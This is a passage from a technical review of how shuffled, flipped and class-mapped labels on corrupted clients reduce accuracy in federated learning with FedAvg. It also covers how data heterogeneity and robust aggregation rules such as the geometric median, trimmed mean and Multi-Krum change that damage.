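Li and colleagues tested shuffled and flipped labels under otherwise identical conditions, in work first released in 2021 and revised in 2022. The CIFAR-10 test used the set-up described earlier, with 20 of 100 clients per round, an iid split and a small convolutional network. On FEMNIST, each of 1,039 clients held one writer's characters, in 62 classes. In a third test, a network learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays, and each of 71 clients held one role's lines.

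They corrupted either 30% or 50% of the clients and tested no smaller share. They repeated every experiment with five random seeds. The seed determined which clients were corrupted and the order in which the server drew clients. The table shows FedAvg's mean accuracy on clean test data. The last two columns can be calculated from the others if the ± figures are standard deviations over the five runs.

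| Dataset and clean accuracy | Corrupted share | Shuffled | Flipped to a single label | Flipped minus shuffled | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 73.59 ± 0.44 | 30% | 61.17 ± 1.81 | 65.01 ± 2.38 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 47.00 ± 7.51 | 51.75 ± 7.75 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| FEMNIST, 82.12 ± 0.20 | 30% | 61.91 ± 21.33 | 70.19 ± 10.17 | 8.3 | 10.6 |
| FEMNIST | 50% | 39.69 ± 20.80 | 48.53 ± 23.49 | 8.8 | 14.0 |
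| Shakespeare, 53.80 ± 0.33 | 30% | 51.98 ± 0.48 | 52.08 ± 0.39 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Shakespeare | 50% | 47.70 ± 4.96 | 41.85 ± 16.18 | −5.9 | 7.6 |

With 30% of clients corrupted, shuffling labels lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 12.4 points, and single-label flipping lowered it by 8.6. The false labels caused these losses, not a shortage of useful data. When Li and colleagues left the labels alone and added heavy noise to the images on 30% of clients, accuracy was 73.75%, about the same as with clean data.

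Shuffling did more damage than flipping in five of the six comparisons, but only the gap for CIFAR-10 at 30% is large compared with its standard error. A significance test (Welch's t-test) gives that gap a p-value of about 0.02, meaning that a gap this large would appear in about one experiment in 50 if the two corruptions were equally harmful. With six comparisons, however, the chance of getting at least one such result by luck is about one in eight. The evidence that shuffling is worse is therefore suggestive for CIFAR-10 at 30% and weak elsewhere.

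Shuffled and flipped labels did almost the same harm on Shakespeare at 30%. At 50%, flipped labels did more harm on average, but the gap was smaller than its standard error.

### Runs that collapse

The large spreads on FEMNIST suggest that some runs failed while others did fairly well. With 30% of clients shuffled, accuracy averaged 61.91% with a standard deviation of 21.33 points. If the results followed a bell curve, about one run in six would have beaten the clean accuracy of 82%, which is hardly plausible. Lopsided results fit better. For example, four runs at about 71% and one at 24% would give the reported mean and spread, as would three at about 77% and two at 39%.

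The same calculation for flipped labels gives four runs at about 75% and one at 52%, so the difference between the two FEMNIST averages could come mostly from how badly one or two runs failed. If the spreads are typical, reliably detecting a gap of 8 points would take roughly 60 runs of each kind.

An average is also a poor measure of the risk to someone who trains a model only once. In the four-to-one example, a run with shuffled labels would usually lose about 11 points and occasionally 58, but never the average of 20.

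Li and colleagues plotted training curves for FEMNIST with half the clients corrupted and found that FedAvg diverged under both shuffling and flipping. When a model's accuracy swings instead of settling, its final value depends partly on when training stops.

Sampling contributes to the swings at a 50% share. On CIFAR-10, corrupted clients outnumber honest ones in about 40% of rounds, based on a count of the possible draws. At a 30% share, they outnumber them in fewer than 1% of rounds, and the spread on CIFAR-10 is much smaller as well. Sampling cannot explain the large spread on FEMNIST at 30%, since a round of 32 clients rarely has a corrupted majority either. Handwriting differs between writers, so it may matter which writers had bad labels, but Li and colleagues did not investigate this.

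### Why equal numbers of wrong labels might hurt unequally

If the gap on CIFAR-10 is real, it probably arises during local training. At the first gradient step after the server sends out the global model, the gradient at output $i$ is $p_i - y_i$. For a shuffled client with balanced classes, $y_i$ averages 0.1 for every class, whatever the image shows. It also averages 0.1 across flipped clients whose targets are spread evenly, so the average gradient is $p_i - 0.1$ in both cases. If clients took only one step per round, the two corruptions would therefore have the same effect on average, apart from differences caused by an uneven draw of targets.

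After that step, the two kinds of client start to differ. Suppose the global model gives the true class a probability of 0.95 and each of the other nine classes about 0.0056. A client whose labels are all 4 and a client with shuffled labels both start with an average loss of about 4.7.

The client with only 4s can easily reduce its loss by raising the bias for class 4, a constant that networks usually add to each class's score. Raising it by about 8 gives that label a probability of 0.95 or more on every image, and the loss falls below 0.06. The gradients are then tiny, so further training barely changes the layers that recognise shapes.

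A shuffled client has no such shortcut, because no single label fits its data. Without memorising individual images, it can do no better than give every class a probability of 0.1, which discards what the global model had learned and gives a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. To reduce the loss further, it has to memorise each image's arbitrary label, which involves the whole network.

Averaging also treats the two kinds of update differently. Softmax probabilities do not change when all scores rise by the same amount:

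$$\frac{e^{o_i + s}}{\sum_j e^{o_j + s}} = \frac{e^{o_i}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}}$$

If ten flipped clients each raise the bias of a different class by $s$, the average raises all ten equally and the predictions don't change. With fewer flipped clients, the effects cancel only partly. Suppose six of the 20 clients in a round are flipped, the expected number at a 30% share, and each raises the bias of its own label by 8. If the six clients have different labels, the average raises each of those biases by 8/20 = 0.4. If they all have the same label, its bias rises by 2.4. In the example above, the true class leads each other class by about 5.1, so a clear image is still classified correctly in both cases, but many more borderline images would change class in the second.

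Updates from shuffled clients do not cancel in this way, because making the model less certain lowers the loss on every shuffled client's data. The parts of the updates that make the model forget add up, even though the clients memorise different labels.

This explanation is a hypothesis, because Li and colleagues compared the accuracy of the finished models and did not test why shuffling did more harm on CIFAR-10. It also simplifies local training, since a client whose examples all have the same label changes its earlier layers somewhat before the output layer has adjusted.

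### Testing the explanation

If the hypothesis is right, the gap should grow as clients make more passes through their data between averages, because memorisation takes repeated passes. The three datasets fall in the expected order. At a 30% share, the gap was 0.1 points on Shakespeare with one local epoch, 3.8 points on CIFAR-10 with five, and 8.3 points on FEMNIST with 20.

Three points from three different tasks are weak evidence, especially since the FEMNIST gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The order of the tasks also changes if local training is measured in steps instead of epochs. A Shakespeare client took roughly 470 steps per round on average, because it had more data and used smaller batches, while a CIFAR-10 client took about 40 and a FEMNIST client about 60. Varying only the number of local epochs on one dataset would be a much better test.

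Measurements of client updates partly support this explanation. In the comparison by Jebreel and colleagues, relabelling one class turned the output layer's update by 69° and the whole network's by less than half a degree, as expected if the output layer absorbs consistent errors. But nine tenths of that client's labels were correct, and confirming the part of the explanation about shuffled labels would require a comparable measurement for a shuffled client.

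Stripelis, Abram and Ambite (2022), in *Performance Weighting for Robust Federated Learning Against Corrupted Sources*, trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, all of which trained for four local epochs in every round. In one test the clients held very unequal amounts of data, and the three largest had random labels. Because these three held about 72% of the images, they had the same share of FedAvg's weight. The global model did well at first, but its accuracy then quickly fell to about 25%, a pattern that looks like memorisation.

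The mixture formula predicts no such fall. With 72% of the weight on random labels, the true label would still get about 0.36 and each wrong label about 0.07, a ratio of about five to one. A network that learned only general patterns should therefore have kept most of its accuracy. The late decline suggests that the network began to fit individual wrong labels, although the test does not rule out other kinds of instability. The test also provides little evidence about corrupted clients that hold a minority of the weight, since here they held most of it.

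Stripelis and colleagues contrast this fragility with centralised training, where earlier work found that networks can withstand having more than 90% of their labels shuffled. They did not train a centralised model on the same data, so their experiment does not show how much of the damage comes from federated averaging.

More recent evidence shows that a global model can resist scattered errors for a while. In *Different Corruptions, Different Signals*, Scott, Luo and Ho (2026) gave random wrong labels to 20% to 60% of the examples on two to eight of ten clients, and kept those labels fixed throughout training. They trained with FedAvg for 50 rounds on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The mix of classes differed between clients.

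They then compared the global model's loss on pairs of images from the same client, one mislabelled and one correctly labelled. The mislabelled image had the higher loss in about 85% of pairs on CIFAR-10 and 95% on SVHN. Several measures of the model's uncertainty that ignore the label showed no difference between the two images. This suggests that the model still predicted the mislabelled images' true classes rather than their wrong labels.

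Scott and colleagues give an explanation similar to the one from the mixture formula. Even on a client with 60% of its labels wrong, 40% of the images of a given class have the right label, and each of the nine wrong labels accounts for less than 7%, so the right label is still the most common. If all the errors went to one wrong class instead, that wrong label would outnumber the right one by 60 to 40. Scott and colleagues warn that such class-consistent flips could change their result, but they did not test them.

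Their experiment is only a limited check on memorisation. They measured losses on each client's validation images, not its training images, so they could have missed memorised training labels. They also ran only 50 rounds, compared with the 2,000 that Li and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10, and a fully shuffled client has no surplus of correct labels to guide it. Finally, the training loss had an extra term that lets the network allow for uncertain examples, which may have reduced the influence of wrong labels.

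### When every corrupted client uses the same label

In the Li experiments, each client with flipped labels drew its own target label. In *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2019) compared shuffling with assigning the same constant label to all data on every corrupted source, and found the opposite order of harm.

The experiment used 37,322 photographs of animals and trained classifiers to answer 85 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the animal is black. Each classifier was a logistic regression on 100 image features from a network already trained on other photographs. 30,000 of the animal photographs were divided into 60 groups of 500. One group was always clean, and the other 59 represented separate data sources. The corrupted sources had either every label changed to "yes" or their labels shuffled.

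They trained on the pooled data, not with FedAvg. For a linear model, the results are still informative about FedAvg, since averaging after every full gradient step is equivalent to pooling. They repeated each setting 100 times and counted the questions on which pooling did significantly worse than a robust method guided by the clean group. With no corrupted sources, the two methods did equally well on all 85 questions, so the count is a rough measure of the harm from the bad labels.

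| Corrupted sources, of 59 | All labels "yes" | All labels shuffled | Half the labels "yes" | Half the labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 82 | 51 | 52 | 0 |
| 30 | 85 | 69 | 73 | 9 |
| 40 | 85 | 74 | 82 | 31 |

With ten corrupted sources (about 17%), giving them all the same constant label did significant harm on 61 of the 85 questions, while shuffling their labels did so on only four. This fits the cancellation argument, because when every label from the corrupted sources is "yes", the shifts all go in the same direction and don't offset each other.

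It also fits the idea that shuffled labels do harm because models memorise them. A linear model with about 100 parameters cannot memorise 30,000 arbitrary labels, so most of the shuffled labels' effects average out. The neural networks in the federated experiments had far more capacity to memorise.

The comparison is not quite even, because the two corruptions often produced different numbers of wrong labels. If half the animals have an attribute, both make half of a source's labels wrong. If only 20% have it, changing every label to "yes" makes 80% wrong, while shuffling makes 32% wrong. Some of the extra harm from the constant label on rare attributes must come from this difference. The table also counts only questions, not the size of the loss on each.

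Accidental mislabelling usually affects only some of a source's labels. When Konstantinov and Lampert changed 20% of the labels on each corrupted source, shuffling never did significant harm, even with all 59 sources corrupted, and the constant label did significant harm on at most two of the 85 questions.

### One damaged class or many

Source-to-target flipping is harder to rank against shuffling because the two change very different numbers of labels. Stripelis and colleagues tested both on the same ten clients. When each client held the same amount of data, shuffling the labels on three clients gave random labels to 30% of all images. Relabelling airplanes as birds on three clients changed the labels of 30% of the airplanes, but only 3% of all images.

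The experiments compared shuffled and flipped labels by overall accuracy, which makes shuffling look worse almost by definition, because it can damage all ten classes instead of mainly one. When airplanes were relabelled as birds, FedAvg fell behind the other methods tested most clearly with five or six of the ten clients corrupted. This is where the mixture formula puts the tipping point, since half the airplanes are then labelled "bird".

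Yet recall for a class can fall well before that point. When Tolpegin and colleagues corrupted 30% of clients, recall for dogs fell by about 50 percentage points, even though "dog" still led the mixture by 0.70 to 0.30.

Flipping can do more harm than shuffling per wrong label, although the ranking per client is different. When Tolpegin and colleagues flipped 4% of labels on CIFAR-10, overall accuracy fell by 3.9 points, or about one point for each per cent of wrong labels. In the shuffling experiments of Li and colleagues, 27% or 45% of labels were wrong, and accuracy fell by between 0.46 and 0.59 points for each per cent. The comparison is rough because the models and training differed. The ranking also holds only near the tipping point. When Tolpegin and colleagues corrupted 10% of clients, which made 1% of labels wrong, accuracy fell by just 0.3 points.

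Experiments with class-map flipping should show the largest losses. Yin and colleagues' logistic regression results suggest this, since a class map on 5% of machines did more harm than random labels on 10%, although the two tests also used different training methods.

### What to expect at smaller shares

Li and colleagues tested no share of corrupted clients below 30%, so their ranking may not apply to the small minorities that matter most in practice. At a 10% share, the mixture formula gives the true label a probability of 0.91 under shuffling and 0.90 when the corrupted clients agree on a wrong label. The strongest wrong label gets 0.01 under shuffling and 0.10 when they agree. All the corruptions are far from the tipping point at that share, and any difference between them should be harder to detect against the variation between runs.

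The ranking could reverse in a small federation. If only one hospital in ten is corrupted and its software labels every patient "healthy", no other hospital has a different constant label to offset the shift, so single-label flipping behaves like the coordinated version that Konstantinov and Lampert tested. With ten classes and equally weighted hospitals, a shift of 8 in that hospital's model would raise the averaged model's score for "healthy" by 0.8. The patients most at risk of a wrong diagnosis would be those whose illness the model could barely distinguish from good health.

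## How differences between clients' data change the damage

Most of the calculations so far assumed that clients hold similar data, but real clients specialise. A cancer hospital sees more tumours than a children's hospital, and some people mostly photograph their dogs. A corrupted client may therefore hold most of the examples of some class, and honest clients' updates may differ more from one another. Uneven data also lower accuracy when every label is correct, so measuring the damage from bad labels requires a comparison with training on correct labels under the same division of the data.

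### Dividing a dataset unevenly

Experimenters usually create such differences with a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of proportions that add up to one. El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini (2025), in *Poison to Detect*, draw a set of class proportions for each client and then fill its dataset to match. A number called the concentration, α, controls how even the proportions are. With $K$ classes, each class makes up $1/K$ of a client's data on average, with a standard deviation of

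$$\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{K^2(K\alpha+1)}}$$

For four classes, this is about 2 percentage points at α = 100 and 37 points at α = 0.1. The table gives typical counts for three clients with 100 photographs each.

| | Cats | Dogs | Birds | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 100, client A | 24 | 27 | 25 | 24 |
| α = 100, client B | 26 | 23 | 24 | 27 |
| α = 100, client C | 25 | 26 | 28 | 21 |
| α = 0.1, client A | 97 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
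| α = 0.1, client B | 0 | 8 | 0 | 92 |
| α = 0.1, client C | 1 | 99 | 0 | 0 |

At α = 0.1, client A holds 97 of the 98 cats. If its labels are wrong, the system has almost no correctly labelled cats.

*FedCorr* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) instead divides each class among the clients that hold it. This also gives clients different amounts of data, so FedAvg weights them differently. The same α can therefore describe rather different federations in two papers.

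An uneven division also makes label shuffling milder. Averaging the earlier formula for $q$, the fraction of a shuffled client's labels that are wrong, over the first kind of Dirichlet split gives

$$\frac{(K-1)\,\alpha}{K\alpha+1}$$

With ten classes, the average share of a client's labels that shuffling makes wrong, $q$, falls from 90% for iid data to 75% at Dirichlet α = 0.5 and 45% at α = 0.1. Class-map flipping makes every label wrong however skewed the client's data are.

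### When corrupted clients hold much of one class

Suppose 100 clients each hold 600 images of handwritten digits, with 6,000 images of each digit in total, and ten of the clients relabel their 7s as 1s. If the data are iid, those ten clients hold 600 of the 7s, so 5,400 7s are labelled correctly and 600 are labelled as 1s. If the same ten clients instead hold 3,000 of the 7s, making up half of their own data, then a clearly written 7 is as likely to be labelled 1 as 7, even though still only 10% of clients are corrupted and only 5% of all labels are wrong.

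In the mixture formula, δ therefore has to be replaced by $h$, the share of a class that the corrupted clients hold. Leaving out the ten clients would have been better for classifying 7s, because the federation would have kept 3,000 correct examples with no wrong ones to offset them.

The other nine digits become safer. With equal classes and equal clients, $h$ always averages δ across the digits, so clients that hold half of the 7s can hold only about 5.6% of each other digit. Total harm probably still rises under class-map flipping, because losses grow faster than the corrupted share, as Tolpegin and colleagues found. One class at 50% and nine at 5.6% should therefore lose more in total than ten classes at 10%.

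Shuffling does much less harm in the same example. Half of each corrupted client's labels are 7s, so a shuffled 7 has a 50% chance of keeping its label. Overall, 75% of the 7s stay correct, and no single wrong label is given to more than about 3% of them.

This kind of concentration is common in small, uneven federations. If a Dirichlet distribution divides each of ten classes among ten clients, a given client holds more than half of at least one class in about 2% of splits at α = 1, 14% at α = 0.5 and 55% at α = 0.1. When data is concentrated this way, the harm depends heavily on which client is corrupted, as it did in Perifanis and Pavlidis's drawing test.

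### When honest clients pull in different directions

When clients have different data, their models also drift apart during local training. A client that has only images of cats and dogs gets better at separating those two and may get worse at recognising birds. Its update combines changes that help every client with changes that suit only its own data. The client-specific changes point in different directions and largely cancel when averaged, so the honest clients' combined update is smaller and offsets less of the corrupted one.

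Suppose $m$ honest updates all have length 1, and every pair has the same cosine $c$, a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Their mean has a length of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)\,c}{m}}$$

The updates from honest clients tend to point in less similar directions when their data differ more, so they partly cancel when averaged. If nine honest clients each send an update of length 1, and each pair of updates has cosine similarity $c$, their average has length 0.95 at $c$ = 0.9 but 0.45 at $c$ = 0.1. If a tenth, corrupted client also sends an update of length 1 and all ten are weighted equally, it contributes 0.10 to the overall average. The honest clients together contribute 0.86 at $c$ = 0.9 and 0.40 at $c$ = 0.1, so the corrupted client's relative influence is more than twice as large at the lower similarity, even though its update is the same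 length.

The effect nearly disappears in rounds with many clients, because the corrupted clients' data differ too, so their updates also cancel. With 900 honest and 100 corrupted clients, and a cosine of $c$ between any two updates from the same group, the combined honest update is 9.0 times as long as the combined corrupted one at $c$ = 0.9 and 8.7 times as long at $c$ = 0.1. Drift also depends on clients taking several steps between averages. If each client takes a single step on all its data, heterogeneity matters only through the share of each class that corrupted clients hold.

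El Mestari and colleagues offer a bound that separates drift from wrong labels. They studied clients that deliberately flip a few of their own labels to find out whether the server is averaging honestly: if the returned model still reproduces the flips, the server has probably favoured that client's update. To estimate what this check costs in accuracy when the server is honest, they derived

$$\text{loss of accuracy} \;\le\; C\,\frac{\delta\, a}{K} \;+\; O\!\left(\eta^2 E^2 \Delta_{\text{grad}}\right)$$

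Here $\delta$ is the share of the data held by flipping clients, $a$ is the fraction of its rarest class that each flipping client flips, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $E$ is the amount of local training. $\Delta_{\text{grad}}$ is the average squared distance between one client's gradient and the overall gradient. A client's rarest class makes up at most $1/K$ of its data, so at most $\delta a/K$ of all labels in the system are wrong.

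The drift term does not contain δ, so it would be the same if every label were correct. In the bound, heterogeneity therefore lowers accuracy on its own, and no term makes wrong labels more harmful when clients differ more. El Mestari and colleagues conclude that label flipping becomes secondary when clients differ a lot.

That conclusion depends on $C$, the loss of accuracy per wrong label, being a moderate constant. The bound assumes this and a smooth loss function, but gives no value for $C$. In the example of the 7s, $C$ depends on how the data is divided among clients. With iid data, 1% of all labels are wrong and the model still classifies clear 7s correctly, so $C$ is close to zero. If the corrupted clients hold slightly more than half of the 7s, about 5% of labels are wrong and the model could misread every 7. Overall accuracy would then fall by ten points, which makes $C$ about 2.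 $C$ could therefore include the amplification. The bound also assumes that clients flip their rarest class, but a hospital with a faulty diagnostic code may mislabel the condition it treats most.

Their experiment is inconclusive. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images in nine classes, ten of 20 clients flipped 35% of the labels in their rarest class, and accuracy stayed about 2 points below the clean level. The bound gives a similar loss, 1.9 points, if $C$ is 1 and the rarest class makes up a ninth of each client's data. But in an uneven split that class is usually much smaller, so probably fewer than 1.9% of the labels were wrong and each wrong label reduced accuracy more than the similar figures suggest.

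### Harm to particular clients

Average accuracy across clients can understate the harm to clients whose data resemble the corrupted clients' data. Zheng, Zhang and Liu measured this in *FairMean* (September 2026) with ten clients, two of them corrupted. They divided CIFAR-10 among the clients with a concentration of 0.1 and Fashion-MNIST with 0.5. The corrupted clients either replaced labels with random wrong ones or changed them according to a class map. The table shows FedAvg's accuracy for the honest clients and its variance across them.

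| Dataset | Corruption | Average accuracy | Worst-client accuracy | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 71.54% | 54.57% | 40.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random flips | 60.59% | 37.62% | 177.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | Class map | 59.98% | 32.96% | 203.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST | None | 86.90% | 79.38% | 20.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random flips | 77.08% | 58.23% | 141.43 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Class map | 75.65% | 55.82% | 153.12 |

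Average accuracy fell by 10 to 12 points in every test, enough to be noticeable, but the worst-off client lost about twice as much. With clean labels, no client on CIFAR-10 scored below 54.57%, so the client that ended at 32.96% under the class map lost at least 21.6 points. The same calculation for Fashion-MNIST gives a loss of at least 23.6 points. The standard deviation of accuracy across clients roughly doubled on CIFAR-10, from 6 points to 13 or 14, and rose from 4.5 to about 12 on Fashion-MNIST.

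Class concentration could explain losses this large. If each class is divided separately, a given pair of the ten clients together holds most of at least one class in about 84% of splits at α = 0.1 and 48% at α = 0.5. An honest client with mostly examples of such a class would lose the most accuracy. The class map did slightly more harm than random flips in all four comparisons, consistent with the mixture formula, but the gaps in average accuracy are only 0.6 and 1.4 points and have no error ranges.

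Zheng and colleagues did not repeat the test with iid data, so we can't tell from the table how much of the damage comes from heterogeneity. Presumably, the clean averages also cover all ten clients and the others only eight, which makes the averages slightly less comparable. This difference does not affect the minimum losses for the worst client.

### Errors on every client or on a few

Benchmarks of noisy labels use many more wrong labels, and most spread them over all clients, so no client has entirely correct labels. In its main test, *FedNoisy* (Liang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) divided CIFAR-10 among ten clients and trained for 500 rounds of five local epochs. The table gives FedAvg's accuracy, averaged over the last ten rounds and three runs.

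| Wrong labels | iid | Three classes per client | Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | Unequal amounts of data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 73.1% | 78.7% | 91.3% |
| 40%, spread over all classes | 65.1% | 33.0% | 30.4% | 64.3% |
| 40%, one wrong label per class | 57.9% | 44.1% | 42.0% | 57.1% |
| 30% to 50% by client, spread over that client's classes | 65.5% | 17.3% | 26.1% | 62.9% |

Unequal amounts of data hardly mattered, but unequal mixes of classes did. Letting label error rates vary between clients made no difference with iid data but halved accuracy when each client had three classes. In that three-class test, the wrong labels also came only from the client's own classes, so the varying error rates may not account for the whole drop.

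Xu and colleagues tested a more concentrated kind of noise in 2022. They divided CIFAR-10 iid among 100 clients and corrupted labels at only some of them. In the harsher version, they gave random labels to between 50% and 100% of each noisy client's images. With 40% of clients noisy, about 27% of all labels were wrong, and FedAvg's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 88.3%. It fell to 81.2% with 60% noisy and to 72.0% with 80% noisy. On CIFAR-100, making 40% of clients noisy lowered accuracy from 72.4% to 64.4%.

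How accuracy is measured may matter more than whether label errors are concentrated in some clients. When Xu and colleagues made 60% of clients noisy, about 40% of labels were wrong and accuracy fell by 12 points, compared with 26 points in Liang and colleagues' iid test in the table, where errors were spread out. But Xu and colleagues reported the best accuracy of any round, which hides late damage from memorised labels, while Liang and colleagues averaged the last ten rounds. In the shuffling test of Li, Ngai and colleagues, where 27% of labels were also wrong, the finished models lost 12.4 points rather than 4.8. Bhatnagar and colleagues found that the type of model matters too.

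Real annotators' mistakes seem to do less damage than simulated ones. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues trained models on a version of CIFAR-10 with labels from paid annotators, about 40% of them wrong. FedAvg's F1 score was 88.4% with iid data, 83.4% with a Dirichlet split at α = 1 and 73.0% at α = 0.5. In the same benchmark, the score at α = 1 was ten points lower with simulated errors, even though half as many labels were wrong. Annotators probably err most on images that are hard to recognise, which leaves clear images with mostly correct labels.

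### More damage or a lower starting point

Results conflict on whether heterogeneity makes wrong labels more harmful or only lowers the accuracy reached with clean labels. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that also report results with clean labels for each division of the data. The table compares how many points of accuracy FedAvg lost to wrong labels. For Peng and colleagues, it gives the loss for plain gradient averaging instead.

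| Experiment | Wrong labels | Loss, similar clients | Loss, very different clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues (2024), MNIST | All labels on one client in ten | 0.3 | 9.0 to 11.1 |
| Liang and colleagues (2023), CIFAR-10 | 40% of all labels, spread over all classes | 25.8 | 40.1 and 48.3 |
| Liang and colleagues (2023), CIFAR-10 | 40% of all labels, one wrong label per class | 33.0 | 29.0 and 36.7 |

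For a corrupted minority, heterogeneity clearly amplified the damage. Clean accuracy in the experiment of Peng and colleagues stayed near 94% however they divided the digits, so a lower starting point cannot explain the loss. (That the plain average still beat the other methods in the most uneven case concerns the choice of method, not the size of the harm.)

In their benchmark, Liang and colleagues corrupted 40% of the labels before dividing the data among clients, so 40% of each class was wrong however the data was split. When the wrong labels were spread over all classes, the loss was larger if clients' data differed. Class concentration cannot explain this extra loss, which leaves drift or some other effect of local training. When all the mislabeled examples in a class received the same wrong label, the loss was about equal whether clients' data was similar or different.

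Jiang and colleagues' results also suggest that uneven data lowers FedAvg's starting score rather than making label errors more harmful. They raised the worst client's error rate from 40% to 80%, which doubled the average rate. FedAvg's score on CIFAR-10 fell by 19 points at α = 1, 18 at α = 0.5 and 21 when each client held five blocks of images sorted by class. Scores on the more uneven splits were 10 to 15 points lower throughout, but the extra errors reduced scores by about the same amount on every split.

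Part of the disagreement comes from measuring losses in points rather than as a proportion of the original score. The 21-point loss was 36% of the score and the 19-point loss was 26%, so the errors did proportionally more harm to the most uneven split. Accuracy that starts low also has less room to fall. Liang and colleagues saw this when they varied the noise from 10% upwards. With uneven classes, accuracy dropped fastest at low error rates and then levelled off, while with iid data the drop became steeper. Once 60% of labels were flipped, with each class flipped to a single wrong label, uneven data gave better accuracy than iid data. At that rate the wrong label outnumbers the right one, so a model that fits the pooled labels well learns the wrong answer. A small minority of corrupted clients produces low error rates, at which uneven federations were more sensitive.

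Other experiments don't show how uneven data changes the damage because they lack a comparison with clean labels. With noisy labels on 60% of clients, Xu and colleagues measured 81.2% accuracy for iid data and between 67.8% and 78.9% for three uneven splits, but they gave no clean-label accuracy for those splits. Uneven data alone could account for the gap. In *Federated Learning for Malware Image Classification under Data Heterogeneity* (2026), FedAvg with no added label errors lost about 4.5% of its accuracy at α = 0.5 and more than half at α = 0.01.

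The same difficulty affects claims about defences. In *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) concluded that existing robust methods withstand label flipping when data are iid and fail when they are not. In their example, five of 20 clients relabelled 5s as 8s, but the model recognised only about 60% of 5s before any client changed a label.

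## Whether another aggregation rule does better than the plain average

If wrong labels do harm only because the server counts every client, giving corrupted clients less weight should recover the lost accuracy. The server has no access to the labels, so it has to use the clients' updates to infer which clients are corrupted. Robust aggregation rules do this in different ways, and some have done worse than the plain average even with 30% of clients corrupted.

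### Three robust rules on five numbers

Suppose five clients send updates for a model with one parameter. Four honest clients send 3, 5, 6 and 8, and a corrupted client sends −12. The honest updates average 5.5, but the plain average of all five is 2.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. With a single parameter it equals the ordinary median, which is 5 here. It would still be 5 if the corrupted client sent −1,200, but the plain average would drop to about −236.

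The trimmed mean sorts the values, discards a fixed number from each end and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end removes −12 but also 8, which came from an honest client. The remaining values, 3, 5 and 6, average 4.67.

Multi-Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its nearest neighbours, then averages the updates with the lowest scores. With $n$ clients, of which $f$ are assumed to be corrupted, it uses the nearest $n - f - 2$ neighbours, which is two in this example. The nearest neighbours of the update 5 are 6 and 3, so its score is 1² + 2² = 5. The update −12 has a score of 15² + 17² = 514. Averaging the four updates with the lowest scores gives 5.5, which is also the average of the honest clients' updates.

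Now suppose the corrupted client sends an ordinary-looking 4, and the honest clients send 3, 5, 6 and 20. The 20 comes from the only hospital that treats a certain rare disease.

| Rule | Result for −12, 3, 5, 6, 8 | Result for 3, 4, 5, 6, 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the honest clients only | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| Plain average | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| Geometric median | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 4.67 | 5.0 |
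| Multi-Krum | 5.5 | 4.5 |

In the second case, the plain average comes closest to the honest average. The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum discard the unusual hospital and keep the mislabelled client, and the geometric median is barely affected by how far the hospital's update is from the rest.

*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists all three rules as designed for iid data in equal amounts. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean also need an estimate of how many clients are corrupted, which the trimmed mean uses to decide how much to trim. Real updates have thousands or millions of parameters. The trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median treat each parameter separately, and the coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each. The geometric median and Multi-Krum use distances between whole updates.

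### When honest clients look unusual and corrupted ones don't

Jebreel and colleagues plotted clients' updates. In a small MNIST network with about 22,000 parameters and iid data, updates from clients with mislabelled data formed a clearly separate group. In the CIFAR-10 network with 11 million parameters, these updates did not stand out when the plot used whole updates. Jebreel and colleagues point out that early layers learn features that all classes share and that many parameters are redundant, so a change to one class affects only a small part of the update. Dividing the data unevenly among clients blurred the groups even in the small network.

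The same experiments show that a robust rule can work badly when clients are honest. In one MNIST test, each of 100 clients held a single digit. Jebreel and colleagues measured how much recall for the digit 7 varied during training, as the standard deviation divided by the mean. With no corrupted clients, this ratio was 0.27 under plain averaging and 2.50 under the coordinate-wise median. Because recall lies between 0 and 100%, a ratio of 2.50 means that mean recall was below 14%. Only ten clients held any 7s, so the median of most parameters came from clients with none, and the model largely failed to recognize the digit even though every label was correct.

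### The other rules in the shuffling experiment

Li and colleagues ran several robust rules through the same shuffled-label and flipped-label tests as FedAvg. The table gives mean accuracy over five runs, with 30% of clients corrupted in the shuffled and flipped columns. "Clustering" splits clients into two groups by the direction of their updates. Li and colleagues designed the rule in the last row.

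| Rule | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, shuffled | CIFAR-10, flipped | FEMNIST, clean | FEMNIST, shuffled | FEMNIST, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 73.59% | 61.17% | 65.01% | 82.12% | 61.91% | 70.19% |
| Geometric median | 71.36% | 57.86% | 55.47% | 82.11% | 74.36% | 73.80% |
| Multi-Krum | 67.03% | 59.27% | 60.21% | 79.38% | 57.51% | 78.57% |
| Clustering | 71.68% | 52.54% | 52.87% | 82.18% | 81.24% | 81.22% |
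| Loss-based weights | 73.42% | 71.68% | 71.78% | 82.32% | 81.60% | 81.87% |

On CIFAR-10, the geometric median and Multi-Krum both did worse than FedAvg, whether labels were shuffled or flipped. The clearest gap was with flipped labels, where the geometric median trailed FedAvg by 9.5 points, nearly four times the gap's standard error. With shuffled labels, it trailed by 3.3 points, about two standard errors, and Multi-Krum trailed by 1.9 points, which could easily be due to chance. On FEMNIST with shuffled labels, the geometric median beat FedAvg by 12 points, but FedAvg's runs varied so much that the standard error of this gap is about 10 points.

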